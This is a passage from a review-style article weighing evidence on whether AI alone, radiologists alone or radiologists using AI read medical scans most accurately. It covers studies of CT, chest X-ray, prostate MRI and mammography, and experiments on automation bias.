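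*A Multi-Center Benchmark for Abdominal Disease Diagnosis and Report Generation* (2026) tested Merlin and two similar models at two centres. On multiphase scans, taken at several moments after an injection of contrast dye, Merlin's AUC was 0.84 and 0.86 for the pancreas but only 0.61 and 0.62 for the kidneys, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

RADAR, which Alibaba's DAMO Academy and a hospital in Zhejiang published in *Science* in September 2026, did much better on its developers' own tests. According to their abstract, *RADAR*, they trained it on more than 400,000 contrast-enhanced abdominal CT examinations and their reports, without anyone labelling the scans by hand. The software locates each organ, then links that part of the image to the report's description of it. On nearly 40,000 examinations from routine practice, its average AUC was 0.913 over 146 findings in 18 organs,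 according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026).

The developers also had 26 radiologists from 14 institutions read the scans of 300 patients. RADAR did better than all 15 junior radiologists and eight of the 11 senior ones, and the other three seniors did slightly better than RADAR. This is probably the best evidence so far that one system can outperform most unaided radiologists across a broad examination. However, the test used only images, without the symptoms, medical history and laboratory results that radiologists usually draw on.

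An average over 146 findings can hide poor results on some of them. DAMO Academy released RADAR's weights, so other researchers could test it. *Generalist CT Foundation Models for Liver Tumor Differentiation* (2026) tested it on telling apart four types of liver tumour, three malignant and one benign. With no further training, its AUC ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 depending on the tumour type and the timing of the contrast dye. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than chance. When the researchers trained a simple classifier on RADAR's internal features, it separated benign from malignant tumours with an AUC of at least 0.94. So RADAR had extracted the relevant information from the images, but a hospital using it as released would not have benefited. According to Qazinform's *Alibaba's AI detects cancer from CT scans*, DAMO Academy says RADAR is for research only until prospective studies are done.

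*From Bench to Bedside* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a small model that can run on a laptop and writes complete chest X-ray reports, not just lists of findings. On 300 stored X-rays, most of the expert judges preferred the model's report to the published one in only 15.1 percent of cases. In a later prospective comparison with radiologists' reports, the figure was 30 percent. The model was good at spotting tubes and fluid around the lungs, but weak on fractures and other subtle signs.

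### Mosaic's count of extra findings

In November 2026, Mosaic Clinical Technologies released much stronger figures for written reports. Mosaic is a subsidiary of Radiology Partners, whose network includes more than 4,000 US radiologists. The company ran the study itself on its own models, which are still investigational. Cognita, Mosaic's AI lab, built them to read the whole examination along with the previous one and the relevant clinical context, and to draft a report. This gives them some of the information that would otherwise be a radiologist's main advantage over software.

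Mosaic ran the models on 237,905 X-ray and CT examinations that radiologists had already read without AI, and looked for 50 significant conditions. Panels of board-certified radiologists then reviewed a random subset of the cases in which the AI draft, the original report or both flagged something. The panels didn't know whether a finding came from the AI draft or the original report.

Mosaic's main measure is the "enhanced detection rate", which is based on the findings that the panel confirmed and only the AI had flagged. It averaged about 40 percent over the 50 conditions. The rate was 50.4 percent for pancreatic masses on CT, 46.5 percent for collapsed lung on chest X-ray, and 73.4 percent for fractures on head CT. The announcement doesn't give the denominator, but it is most likely the number of confirmed findings in the radiologists' original reports. It can't be the total number of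 confirmed findings, because the highest rate is 109.6 percent.

If so, the rate leaves out whatever the radiologists found and the AI missed. Suppose the original reports contained 100 confirmed pancreatic masses and the AI flagged 50 others. The enhanced detection rate is 50 percent whether the AI also flagged all of the radiologists' 100 or only 40 of them. The AI would have found 150 masses in the first case and 90 in the second, compared with the radiologists' 100. The rate shows how much a radiologist could gain from a second look by the AI, but it can't show that the AI alone is better.

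Taken at face value, an average rate of 40 percent would mean that radiologists reported about 71 percent of the findings that either they or the AI caught (100 of every 140). Some of the omissions may have been deliberate, since a radiologist can leave out an old fracture that doesn't affect the patient's care. The panels also had only the records, so they could agree on a finding that surgery or a biopsy would have ruled out. They never reviewed any disease that both the AI and the original radiologist overlooked.

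The error rates are more useful for comparing the AI drafts with the original reports, because reviewers judged both. On chest X-rays, 91.2 percent of the AI drafts were free of errors, compared with 83.0 percent of the original reports. On X-rays of the abdomen, bones and joints, 3.7 percent of drafts and 6.5 percent of original reports contained a clinically significant error. For CT, the company says only that the drafts' rates were comparable or lower. If independent researchers got the same results at hospitals outside the company's network, it would be hard to argue that AI alone reads X-rays less accurately than the ordinary radiologist.

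### Radiology's Last Exam

Patients and doctors also show scans to general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested five of these models in August 2025 on 50 deliberately difficult cases. Radiologists from several institutions sent in cases, and two experienced radiologists chose those that had a single clear diagnosis visible in the image. The models, four board-certified radiologists and four trainees had to name each diagnosis, with half marks for a partly correct answer. The board-certified radiologists averaged 83 percent and the trainees 45 percent. The best model, GPT-5, got 30 percent, and the worst, Claude Opus 4.1, got 1 percent.

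The test leaves out much of a radiologist's work. Each case is one image, so no one has to find the abnormality among hundreds of slices. The cases also suit radiologists, because radiologists picked ones that radiologists can solve. A set of early pancreatic cancers would put them at a disadvantage.

In November 2025, the same team ran Gemini 3.0 Pro on the same cases and reported the results in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025). The model scored 51 percent through the web interface and averaged 57 percent over three runs at a higher reasoning setting. The gap between the best model and the radiologists had narrowed from 53 percentage points to 26 in about three months.

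RadLE 2.0 followed in 2026, with 200 cases, 16 models and a new panel score. Readers state how confident they are and may answer "I don't know", which scores zero. A confident answer earns full points if it is correct and loses as many if it is wrong. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On accuracy alone, the best model nearly matched the radiologists.

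That model was again Gemini 3 Pro, so none of the newer models tested was more accurate. Developers have released more models since, and the team plans to add new ones as they appear. The two versions of the exam use different cases and scoring, so their results shouldn't be treated as a single trend, but general-purpose models have clearly gone from far behind trainees to roughly matching radiologists' accuracy on this kind of puzzle.

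The models' main weakness is that they can't reliably tell when they are wrong. The Decoder reports that several would have scored much higher by declining to answer more often, and that open-weight and medical models were especially prone to confident mistakes. A rule that divides cases by sending uncertain scans to a radiologist can't work if the software gives its wrong answers with high confidence.

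Radiology-specific models may be well ahead of general ones on routine films. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the developer of a report-drafting model gave AI models mock versions of a British radiology fellowship exam, and no general-purpose model passed a single sheet. But the company ran the test itself and used a pass mark well above the roughly 50 percent that human experts suggested.

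### The missing comparison

RADAR's reader study and the lung-nodule study both support the claim that AI alone can beat the average unaided radiologist, at least on those tasks and without the rest of the patient's file. The CT-checked fracture study shows that some software does not on some tasks. None of the three studies tested whether AI alone beats a radiologist who is using it, because their radiologists hadn't seen the AI's output.

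In a French study of 969 emergency patients, also included in the review by Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues, two commercial fracture programs were 92.2 and 92.7 percent accurate by themselves, emergency physicians were 93 percent accurate, and radiologists using AI were 97.6 percent accurate. A hospital that compared only the programs with its emergency physicians might have concluded that they were about equally good and missed the higher accuracy of radiologists using AI. The radiologists evidently corrected many of the AI's errors without introducing as many of their own.

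Stored scans could at least show whether the AI and the radiologists make the same mistakes. An Australian study in the same review compared an AI with at least 73 radiologists on 540 mammograms and found that the AI and the radiologists largely agreed on which cases were difficult. On the harder cancers, the AI's sensitivity was 81.1 percent and the radiologists' was 67.6 percent. This is discouraging for AI-assisted reading, because the radiologists did worse than the AI on the same cases that were difficult for the AI.

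But even a complete record of the AI's and the radiologists' errors can't show what a radiologist does after seeing the AI's answer. Mosaic Clinical Technologies reports that by late October 2026 its models had drafted reports for nearly 8 million examinations, which radiologists then reviewed. It says radiologists who had used at least 50 drafts were 27 percent more efficient on CT and 31 percent more on X-rays than before. The announcement gives no accuracy figure for the reports they signed, so readers can't tell from it whether the radiologists improved on the drafts.

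## Experiments comparing radiologists, radiologists with AI, and AI alone

Researchers can learn what radiologists do with an AI's answer only by showing it to them and scoring their decisions. The most informative experiments compare radiologists alone, radiologists with AI, and AI alone on the same past scans.

### Reading the same scans twice

Radiologists differ a lot in skill. If one group read with AI and another without it, a few unusually good readers in either group could decide the outcome. Most reader studies therefore have each radiologist read the same scans with and without AI.

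The drawback is that a radiologist who remembers a scan may do better the second time for reasons that have nothing to do with the AI. To limit this, researchers leave a gap between the two sessions, called a washout period, and shuffle the scans. The better studies also have radiologists start with AI on half the scans and without it on the other half, so that any benefit of a second look applies equally to both conditions.

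*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 reader studies. Most left between one week and six months between readings with and without AI. Four left no gap and let readers revise their first answer after seeing the AI's, and another four didn't report any precaution against readers remembering cases. The studies were small, with a median of between five and six readers and about 160 patients, and there were concerns about bias in half of them. In the pooled results, AI raised clinicians' sensitivity from 67 to 79 percent and their specificity from 82 to 87 percent, but Zhao and colleagues say the overall gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. They did not pool results for AI alone.

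Even a well-run reader study differs from clinical work. Many of the distortions in tests of AI alone apply here too. For example, on average, about half the patients in the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed had cancer. Wrong answers also harm nobody, so some radiologists may take less care, and others may flag scans more freely because no patient will have a biopsy as a result. Readers often work on unfamiliar software, and many have only just started using the AI, so the results mostly show how beginners perform.

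### A chest X-ray experiment with 227 radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment behind much of the debate about radiologists and AI. A first version of the paper came out in 2023. Agarwal and Moehring also ran the fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o, together with a third researcher.

They recruited 227 radiologists. Most worked through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and 33 worked for VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group. About 60 percent had used AI tools before. The cases came from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospitals, none of whom had an earlier X-ray. The AI was CheXpert, an academic neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image and gave a probability for each finding. The main analysis covers two findings, airspace opacity and abnormalities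 of the heart and central chest.

Radiologists read under four conditions:

- the X-ray alone
- the X-ray and the clinical history, meaning the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results
- the X-ray and the AI's probabilities
- the X-ray, the history and the AI's probabilities

For each patient, they moved a slider to show how likely each finding was, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

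Most chest findings have no definitive test. For example, only imaging can show that a heart is enlarged, short of surgery or an autopsy. Agarwal and colleagues therefore had five chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York read every case with the patient's history. A finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50 percent. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that panel.

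The researchers ran three versions of the experiment to account for radiologists remembering patients they had already read. In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 under each condition, and never saw the same patient twice. In the second, the VinMec radiologists read 60 patients under all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The gap between sessions seems to have worked, since radiologists' answers moved towards the AI's probability when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it in an earlier session.

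They also checked whether low stakes had made the participants careless. The participants were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for real patients. Offering some of them a cash bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

The AI's AUC was 0.85, which made it more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its output cut the average distance between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18.3 percent, but on average their accuracy did not improve and they took about 4 percent longer. Most of them would therefore have done better to copy the AI's answers than to read with its help.

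The clinical history, however, brought radiologists' probabilities 4 percent closer to the panel's verdict, a modest but statistically significant gain. The panel had also read the history, so the AI, which was given only the image, was at some disadvantage. It still outperformed most of the radiologists.

The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Seeing the AI's output made radiologists more accurate when the AI rated a finding as very unlikely, but less accurate when it gave a middling probability. The AI also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, and hurt those who would otherwise have confidently, and usually correctly, ruled out a finding.

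### Why more information made them worse

In theory, advice lowers accuracy only if people use it badly. To find out how the radiologists were misusing it, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's probability for a patient with and without the AI, and fitted a simple equation:

log odds with AI = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds without AI)

Odds are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Here d is a weight, unrelated to the d that measures how well a reader separates diseased from healthy scans. A perfect reasoner would have b and d both equal to 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved and their own opinion nearly full weight.

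Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20 percent (odds of 1 to 4). The AI then supplies independent evidence that should multiply those odds by ten, raising the chance to 71 percent. With the estimated weights, the radiologist ends up at about 35 percent.

Underweighting the AI's advice can't explain the harm by itself, because a radiologist who always adjusts in the right direction but not far enough still gains a little from each piece of advice. Correlation neglect, in which radiologists ignore the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's, can make advice harmful. The researchers fitted versions of the equation in which radiologists did or didn't allow for this overlap, and the version in which they ignored it fitted far better.

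Ignoring the overlap can mislead a radiologist. Suppose 20 percent of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and puts the chance at 60 percent, while the AI, looking at the same shadow, estimates 30 percent. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence becomes more worried, because 30 percent is above the 20 percent baseline. But if the finding were there, the AI would probably have given that shadow a higher number, so the radiologist should have become less worried.

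The researchers estimated that radiologists risked moving in the wrong direction in this way in 22.5 percent of readings. In those readings, seeing the AI's output moved their probabilities 0.042 further from the panel's verdict, compared with an average distance of 0.22. In another 25.1 percent, where ignoring the overlap does no harm, the AI brought them 0.095 closer. In the remaining 52.4 percent, they moved in the right direction but could overshoot, and ended up 0.032 further away. Weighted by frequency, the three changes add up to almost zero.

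Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether fear of lawsuits makes radiologists follow the AI when it flags a possible finding but not when it indicates that a finding is absent. The data don't fit that explanation. Radiologists did lower their probability estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and the AI helped them most in those cases.

### Why they would send each case to one or the other

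The radiologists' judgments contained information that the AI's predictions lacked. When Agarwal and colleagues combined the radiologists' unaided probabilities with the AI's, using a statistical formula fitted to the same data, the AUC rose from the AI's 0.85 to 0.88. Combining radiologists and AI could therefore outperform either alone on these X-rays, but the radiologists did not achieve this when they saw the AI's output and made their own judgments.

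They then worked out which X-rays should go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist with AI. They assumed a radiologist's reading cost $10 per patient and the AI's was free, and estimated from the radiologists' choices that a false alarm was about half as bad as a missed finding. Nobody knows the dollar cost of a missed finding, so they varied it.

For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost increases, the share of cases that should involve a radiologist rises to 51 percent, and in most of those the radiologist should not see the AI's output. The most accurate division of cases led to fewer costly errors than having an unaided radiologist read everything, and it cut the cost of reading by about 49 percent.

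So few cases go to AI-assisted reading because it is rarely the best choice at any level of AI confidence. When the AI was confident that nothing was there, its advice helped radiologists, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was unsure, unaided radiologists did better than both the AI alone and radiologists using it. AI assistance didn't save time to make up for this. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should mostly "work next to as opposed to with AI".

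This conclusion depends on radiologists continuing to make these errors. If they combined the two sources of evidence perfectly, AI-assisted reading would handle a large share of cases once a missed finding cost more than $100, though the AI would still decide 21 percent of cases alone if a missed finding cost $10,000. Whether training or better displays can reduce the errors is therefore a central question for anyone who wants radiologists and AI to read the same scans.

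Gao and colleagues reused readings from this experiment and found that if radiologists' time were free, the best single arrangement to use for every X-ray was AI-assisted reading. Choosing an arrangement for each X-ray separately scored only 0.025 higher on their 0-to-1 scale. Their test set was small, so this doesn't overturn the larger analysis, but it suggests that the case against AI-assisted reading is weaker when radiologists' time is free.

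CheXpert is also an old model that reads one image and gives only probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues say their conclusion may not hold for generative AI, which can draft a report or answer a question. They analysed each finding separately, whereas a radiologist has to report on the whole X-ray. If a hospital used AI to check for airspace opacity and a radiologist to check the outline of the heart, someone would still need to open nearly every image.

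### Prostate MRI with biopsies as the standard

A panel's opinion is a weak reference standard, and the finding applied to only 78 percent of radiologists. The 2025 prostate MRI experiment is stronger on both counts. *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI assistance raised radiologists' AUC from 0.882 to 0.916, while the AI alone reached 0.947.

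The 61 readers came from 53 centres in 17 countries, and 34 of them counted as experts because they had read more than 1,000 prostate scans in total and read more than 200 a year. Of the 360 men, 122 had clinically significant cancer, a tumour aggressive enough to need attention. Tissue from a biopsy or surgery confirmed these cancers, and the researchers required at least three years of follow-up to confirm that a man was free of one. Each reader assessed 60 of the men twice, four weeks apart, once with AI and once without. For half of the men, the reading with AI came first. The AI, which combined the five best systems from an earlier competition, marked suspicious areas and gave each man a score from 1 to 10.

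AI assistance closed about half the gap between the unaided readers and the AI. Readers changed their rating in a third of assessments. They reclassified a man from negative to positive in 278 of the 3,660 assessments and from positive to negative in 330. These reclassifications matter because a positive scan usually leads to a biopsy. Assistance raised the experts' AUC by 0.018 and the other readers' by 0.053.

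Readers responded to uncertain advice much as readers of chest X-rays did. When the AI's score was between 4 and 6, readers who saw it chose the "equivocal" category more often than when they read unaided. At a score of 6, the share of equivocal ratings rose from 24 to 29 percent. Low scores led readers to clear more men and high scores led them to flag more, but middling scores made them more suspicious. Twilt and colleagues suggest that the readers, who had practised on six examples beforehand, might have gained more with longer training.

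This is the best evidence so far that AI alone can beat radiologists who are using it, but it has real limits. The AI had already done well on scans from this consortium, and most of the scans came from one manufacturer's machines. SCARLET-1's AUCs on men from outside its training data were all below 0.90. The groups of men differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but an AI that dropped to that level at a new hospital could no longer outperform radiologists as good as these. The readers also used an unfamiliar online workstation.

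The radiologists may still have had something to add. Their AUC was 0.882 and the AI's was 0.947. Under the two-reader model of correlated errors, combining a radiologist's score with the AI's could improve on the AI alone if the correlation between their errors was below about 0.73. Twilt and colleagues don't test a formula for combining the scores, but they propose that the AI alone diagnose the patients it is most confident about, with radiologists reading the rest.

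### When a formula has the last word

Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) did test such a combination in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*. Doctors often inject a contrast dye during an MRI because parts of some brain tumours then light up, or "enhance", which helps surgeons plan an operation. Some patients can't have the dye safely. The researchers asked if a reader could use the scans taken before the injection to predict whether a tumour would enhance.

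Eleven consultant radiologists from six London hospitals each assessed 100 patients, half of whom had enhancing tumours. The reference standard came mainly from the scans taken after the injection, which neither the radiologists nor the AI had. Ruffle and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Who made the prediction | Balanced accuracy |
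|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 0.698 |
| Radiologist who saw the AI's prediction | 0.743 |
| AI alone | 0.824 |
| AI adjusted by the radiologist's answer | 0.841 |

For the last row, the researchers wrote a rule that combined the AI's score with the radiologist's answer and stated confidence when the AI was unsure. They tuned the rule on some of the data and tested it on the rest.

The same radiologists and the same AI therefore scored 0.743 when the radiologist made the final decision and 0.841 when the rule did. That gap is the study's most useful result. The rule's advantage over the AI alone is much less certain, because it is only 0.017 and the margin of error on each score is about 0.05 either way. Most of the improvement came from specificity, which rose from 72.7 to 77.9 percent, while sensitivity fell by one percentage point.

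The radiologists always read the scans unaided first, then again with the AI's prediction within the same week. Ruffle and colleagues chose that order so that nobody could remember the AI's prediction while reading unaided. Practice or memory may therefore account for some of the radiologists' gain with AI, and some of the fall in their reading time from 46 to 31 seconds per patient. Neither can explain why the AI alone did better, since a second look at the same scans could only have helped the radiologists.

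The task favours the AI. Radiologists normally look at the contrast scan to see whether a tumour enhances and have little reason to practise guessing without it, whereas the developers trained the AI to do this on nearly 10,000 patients. The radiologists' unaided balanced accuracy of 0.698 is far below their performance on their usual work.

### When sensitivity and specificity disagree

In the paediatric study *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), whether AI alone beat AI-assisted reading depends on which of the reported results one considers. In intussusception, one part of a young child's bowel slides into the next, which can cut off its blood supply. Ultrasound detects it reliably, but children usually have an abdominal X-ray first, and the signs on it are faint. The AI is meant to identify from the X-ray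 which children need an ultrasound.

The test set was X-rays of 158 children from two hospitals that had supplied no training data. Ultrasound had found intussusception in 49 of the children. The readers were a first-year trainee, a second-year trainee and a paediatric radiologist with more than ten years' experience. They read the X-rays unaided, then again six months later with the AI's scores and heatmaps.

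With AI, the readers had a specificity of 93 percent and a sensitivity of 47.6 percent, while the AI alone had 81.7 percent on both. Looking at only one measure would therefore give a misleading comparison. Converting the percentages into numbers of children makes it easier to weigh them together.

| | Flagged, of 49 children with intussusception | Flagged, of 109 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided reading (average reader) | 24 | 25 |
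| AI-assisted reading (average reader) | 23 | 8 |
| AI alone | 40 | 20 |

The AI alone would have sent 17 more sick children for ultrasound than the average AI-assisted reader, along with 12 more children who didn't need it. A missed intussusception can kill part of the bowel, while an unnecessary ultrasound takes some time and money, so the AI alone was clearly the better screener for this group of children. If only 5 percent of children had the condition, the AI alone would have led to about six more unnecessary ultrasounds for each additional sick child it found. That still looks worthwhile, but it might not be for a hospital with one ultrasound operator at night.

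The readers evidently used the AI to dismiss suspicions but not to raise them. On average, each reader must have ruled out intussusception in at least 17 children whom the AI had correctly flagged. How the scores looked may partly explain this. The AI's threshold was about 0.30, so a child who scored 0.35 counted as positive when the researchers evaluated the AI alone. But a radiologist who saw 0.35 for intussusception next to a higher score for "no intussusception" could reasonably have been reassured.

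The AUCs can mislead too. Lee and colleagues report an overall AUC of 0.792 for the assisted readers and 0.862 for the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. But none of the three readers had an AUC above 0.723 with AI. Each reader answered only yes or no, so these individual AUCs are the average of the reader's sensitivity and specificity. The AI's AUC instead measures how well its graded score ranks the children. Averaging sensitivity and specificity for the AI as well gives it 0.817, compared with 0.703 for the average assisted reader and 0.634 for the average unaided reader. With three readers and 49 sick children, none of these numbers is precise, but on this measure AI-assisted reading again falls between unaided reading and AI alone.

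### Pooled results from many fields

That pattern is common outside radiology. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, teams of people and AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (Hedges' g), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

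According to Margondai and colleagues, when people were better than the AI, the team did better than either alone (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). A plausible explanation is that people can tell when a weaker adviser is wrong more easily than they can tell when a stronger one is right. The AI was the stronger partner in the prostate, brain tumour and intussusception experiments, and for most of the chest X-ray readers. Vaccaro and colleagues' results would therefore lead us to expect the losses compared with AI alone.

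The average of −0.23 should carry less weight than the split. Results varied enormously between experiments, and radiology was only one of many fields studied, so the average is not an estimate for radiologists. The comparison is also strict, because when the person and the AI are about equally good, chance alone will put one of them ahead in a small experiment, and the team is then compared with that higher score.

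In later work, people working with AI still do worse on average than the better of the two alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on people supervising AI, notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among the experiments from 2022 and 2023, which could have been the start of an improvement. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a much larger, automated successor from the same group, found a g of −0.35 against the better partner. Only 171 of its 1,955 results include a score for the AI alone, so the rest can show whether AI helps people but not whether people help the AI.

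One objection is that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that most gave participants no feedback on whether their answers were right. Teams did somewhat better in those that gave feedback, though the evidence is tentative because the experiments differed in many other ways. In practice, radiologists find out whether they were right for only some patients, often weeks later, from a biopsy or another scan.

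There is much less pooled evidence within radiology. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* pooled 29 results for AI alone, with a sensitivity of 89 percent and a specificity of 92 percent. It pooled seven results for unaided readers (83 percent sensitivity, 93 percent specificity) and only three for AI-assisted readers (88 and 93 percent). AI-assisted reading and AI alone are practically level on these figures, but the three groups come from different studies with different patients, so the comparison is much weaker than one in which everyone reads the same scans. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues judged the studies in their review too varied to pool, although AI consistently helped readers in the X-ray studies.

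## Experiments on how radiologists use AI advice

Radiologists can underweight an AI's advice and override it when it is right, as Agarwal and colleagues found with chest X-rays. The opposite error is automation bias, in which they accept advice they should have rejected. Warning radiologists not to trust the software too much would reduce automation bias but make underweighting worse.

### Telling the two errors apart

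In the clearest test, readers commit to an answer before they see the AI's, then can revise it. *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024) scores pathologists this way. For cases where the pathologist and the AI first disagree, it reports how often pathologists switched when the AI was right and how often they kept their answer when the AI was wrong. Someone who copies every AI answer scores 100 percent on the first measure and zero on the second, and someone who ignores the AI scores the reverse.

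A good AI makes few errors, so experiments that use its real output offer few chances to observe automation bias. Researchers therefore plant wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which trainees read breast images, counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's planted wrong suggestion. That method also counts trainees who would have made the same mistake without advice. To correct for this, researchers need unaided readings of the same images.

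Counting overrides also shows whether an assisted reader beats the AI alone, which on a yes-or-no question takes more correct overrides than mistaken ones.

### Planted errors in mammograms and brain scans

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed a new AI product had suggested a category for each one, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

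| Readers' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong | Implied score on the 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is a calculation that assumes each group's success rate with correct suggestions applied to all 28 mammograms that had one. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70 percent, and only the very experienced readers did at least that well, even though the suggestions were deliberately unreliable. All three groups also rejected nearly one in five of the correct suggestions. The same readers were therefore accepting wrong suggestions and rejecting correct ones. This doesn't fit well with *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, which treats distrust of AI and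 automation bias as opposite ends of one scale.

Experience protected readers against only some mistakes. According to the same review, experts were misled as easily as trainees when the planted suggestion was too low and accepting it meant downgrading a correct finding. This is worrying if radiologists are supposed to catch cancers the AI misses.

The size of these drops is a poor guide to what happens in hospitals, because an AI would rarely be wrong on 30 percent of cases straight after a perfect start. A later experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested nine readers on MRI scans of the brain's arteries, looking for aneurysms (bulges that can burst). They read the scans with and without AI marks, some of which were false. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3 percent of the falsely marked scans unremarkable when reading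 unaided, but only 23.3 percent when they saw the marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0 to 46.7 percent, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3 percent. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings. Still, the comparison with unaided readings makes it much clearer that the false marks caused the inexperienced readers' errors.

### Commercial tools and unchanged accuracy

In two 2026 studies that used commercial software instead of planted advice, radiologists were about as accurate with AI as without it.

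EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* reports a prospective study by Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich. Five radiologists with one to six years' experience read chest X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients once unaided and once with each of four AI tools, in sessions 14 days apart. With AI, three read faster, by 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four felt more confident. No tool consistently made them more accurate. Several pairings of radiologist and tool were less accurate for lung nodules or fluid around the lungs because of extra false positives.

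Some of those false positives may have been real findings. The reference standard was the final clinical report, supplemented by CT where a patient had one, so flagging a nodule that the original radiologist missed and no CT showed would count as a false positive. The study also compared only assisted and unaided reading, so it doesn't show whether any of the tools would have done better alone.

Confidence in a reading can rise simply because the AI agrees with it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees explained why they had revised mammogram readings after seeing the AI's output. When they changed the category, some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than their first impression. When they changed only their confidence, they did so mainly because they trusted the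 AI.

The other study, *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues, 2026), tested a Siemens product on scans of 100 men, 26 of whom had clinically significant cancer. Six readers, ranging from trainees to experts, rated each scan on PI-RADS, a five-point scale of suspicion, then immediately saw the AI's output and could change their rating. Their AUC was 0.86 unaided and 0.87 with AI, a difference well within chance, and their sensitivity and specificity barely changed.

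The readers changed 35 of their 600 ratings, and trainees made 19 of those changes. Ponsiglione and colleagues give the outcome for 23 of the 35. Readers lowered a suspicious score 15 times, and in five of those cases the man had significant cancer. They raised a low score eight times, and in only one of those cases did the man have it. Of the 23 changes, 11 were in the right direction and 12 in the wrong one.

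We can't tell whether the readers ignored good advice or sensibly ignored advice no better than their own opinion, because there is no score for the AI alone on these 100 men. Ponsiglione and colleagues cite a study in which the same software alone was 70 percent accurate and radiologists' scores were 52 percent accurate. That suggests the readers gave the AI too little weight, but the study used other patients and other radiologists.

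AI assistance did raise accuracy in the 61-reader prostate experiment by Twilt and colleagues, and several things could explain the difference. Their readers saw the AI's output on a fresh reading, so they had no rating from a minute earlier to defend. They changed a third of their ratings, though some would have changed on any second reading. Their AI had also already performed well on similar scans. Ponsiglione's readers worked at a specialist cancer centre, so they probably had less room to improve.

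*Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, which pooled studies of three-dimensional mammography, also found that AI assistance did not significantly improve the performance of junior or senior radiologists.

### Which radiologists gain

AI advice can have an average effect near zero while helping some radiologists a lot and hurting others. If hospitals could predict which radiologists benefit, they could show AI output only to them.

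In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), Yu, Moehring and colleagues looked for predictors of how AI assistance affected 140 of the radiologists from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, this time covering 15 chest X-ray findings. They measured error as the distance, on a 0-to-100 scale, between a radiologist's stated probability and the expert panel's. The effect of AI assistance on individual radiologists' average error ranged from a 1.4-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase. Unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so these shifts were large enough to change a radiologist's rank among colleagues.

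Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and having used AI before did not predict which radiologists would do better with AI advice and which would do worse. The AI's accuracy on the case did matter, since wrong predictions made radiologists' performance worse.

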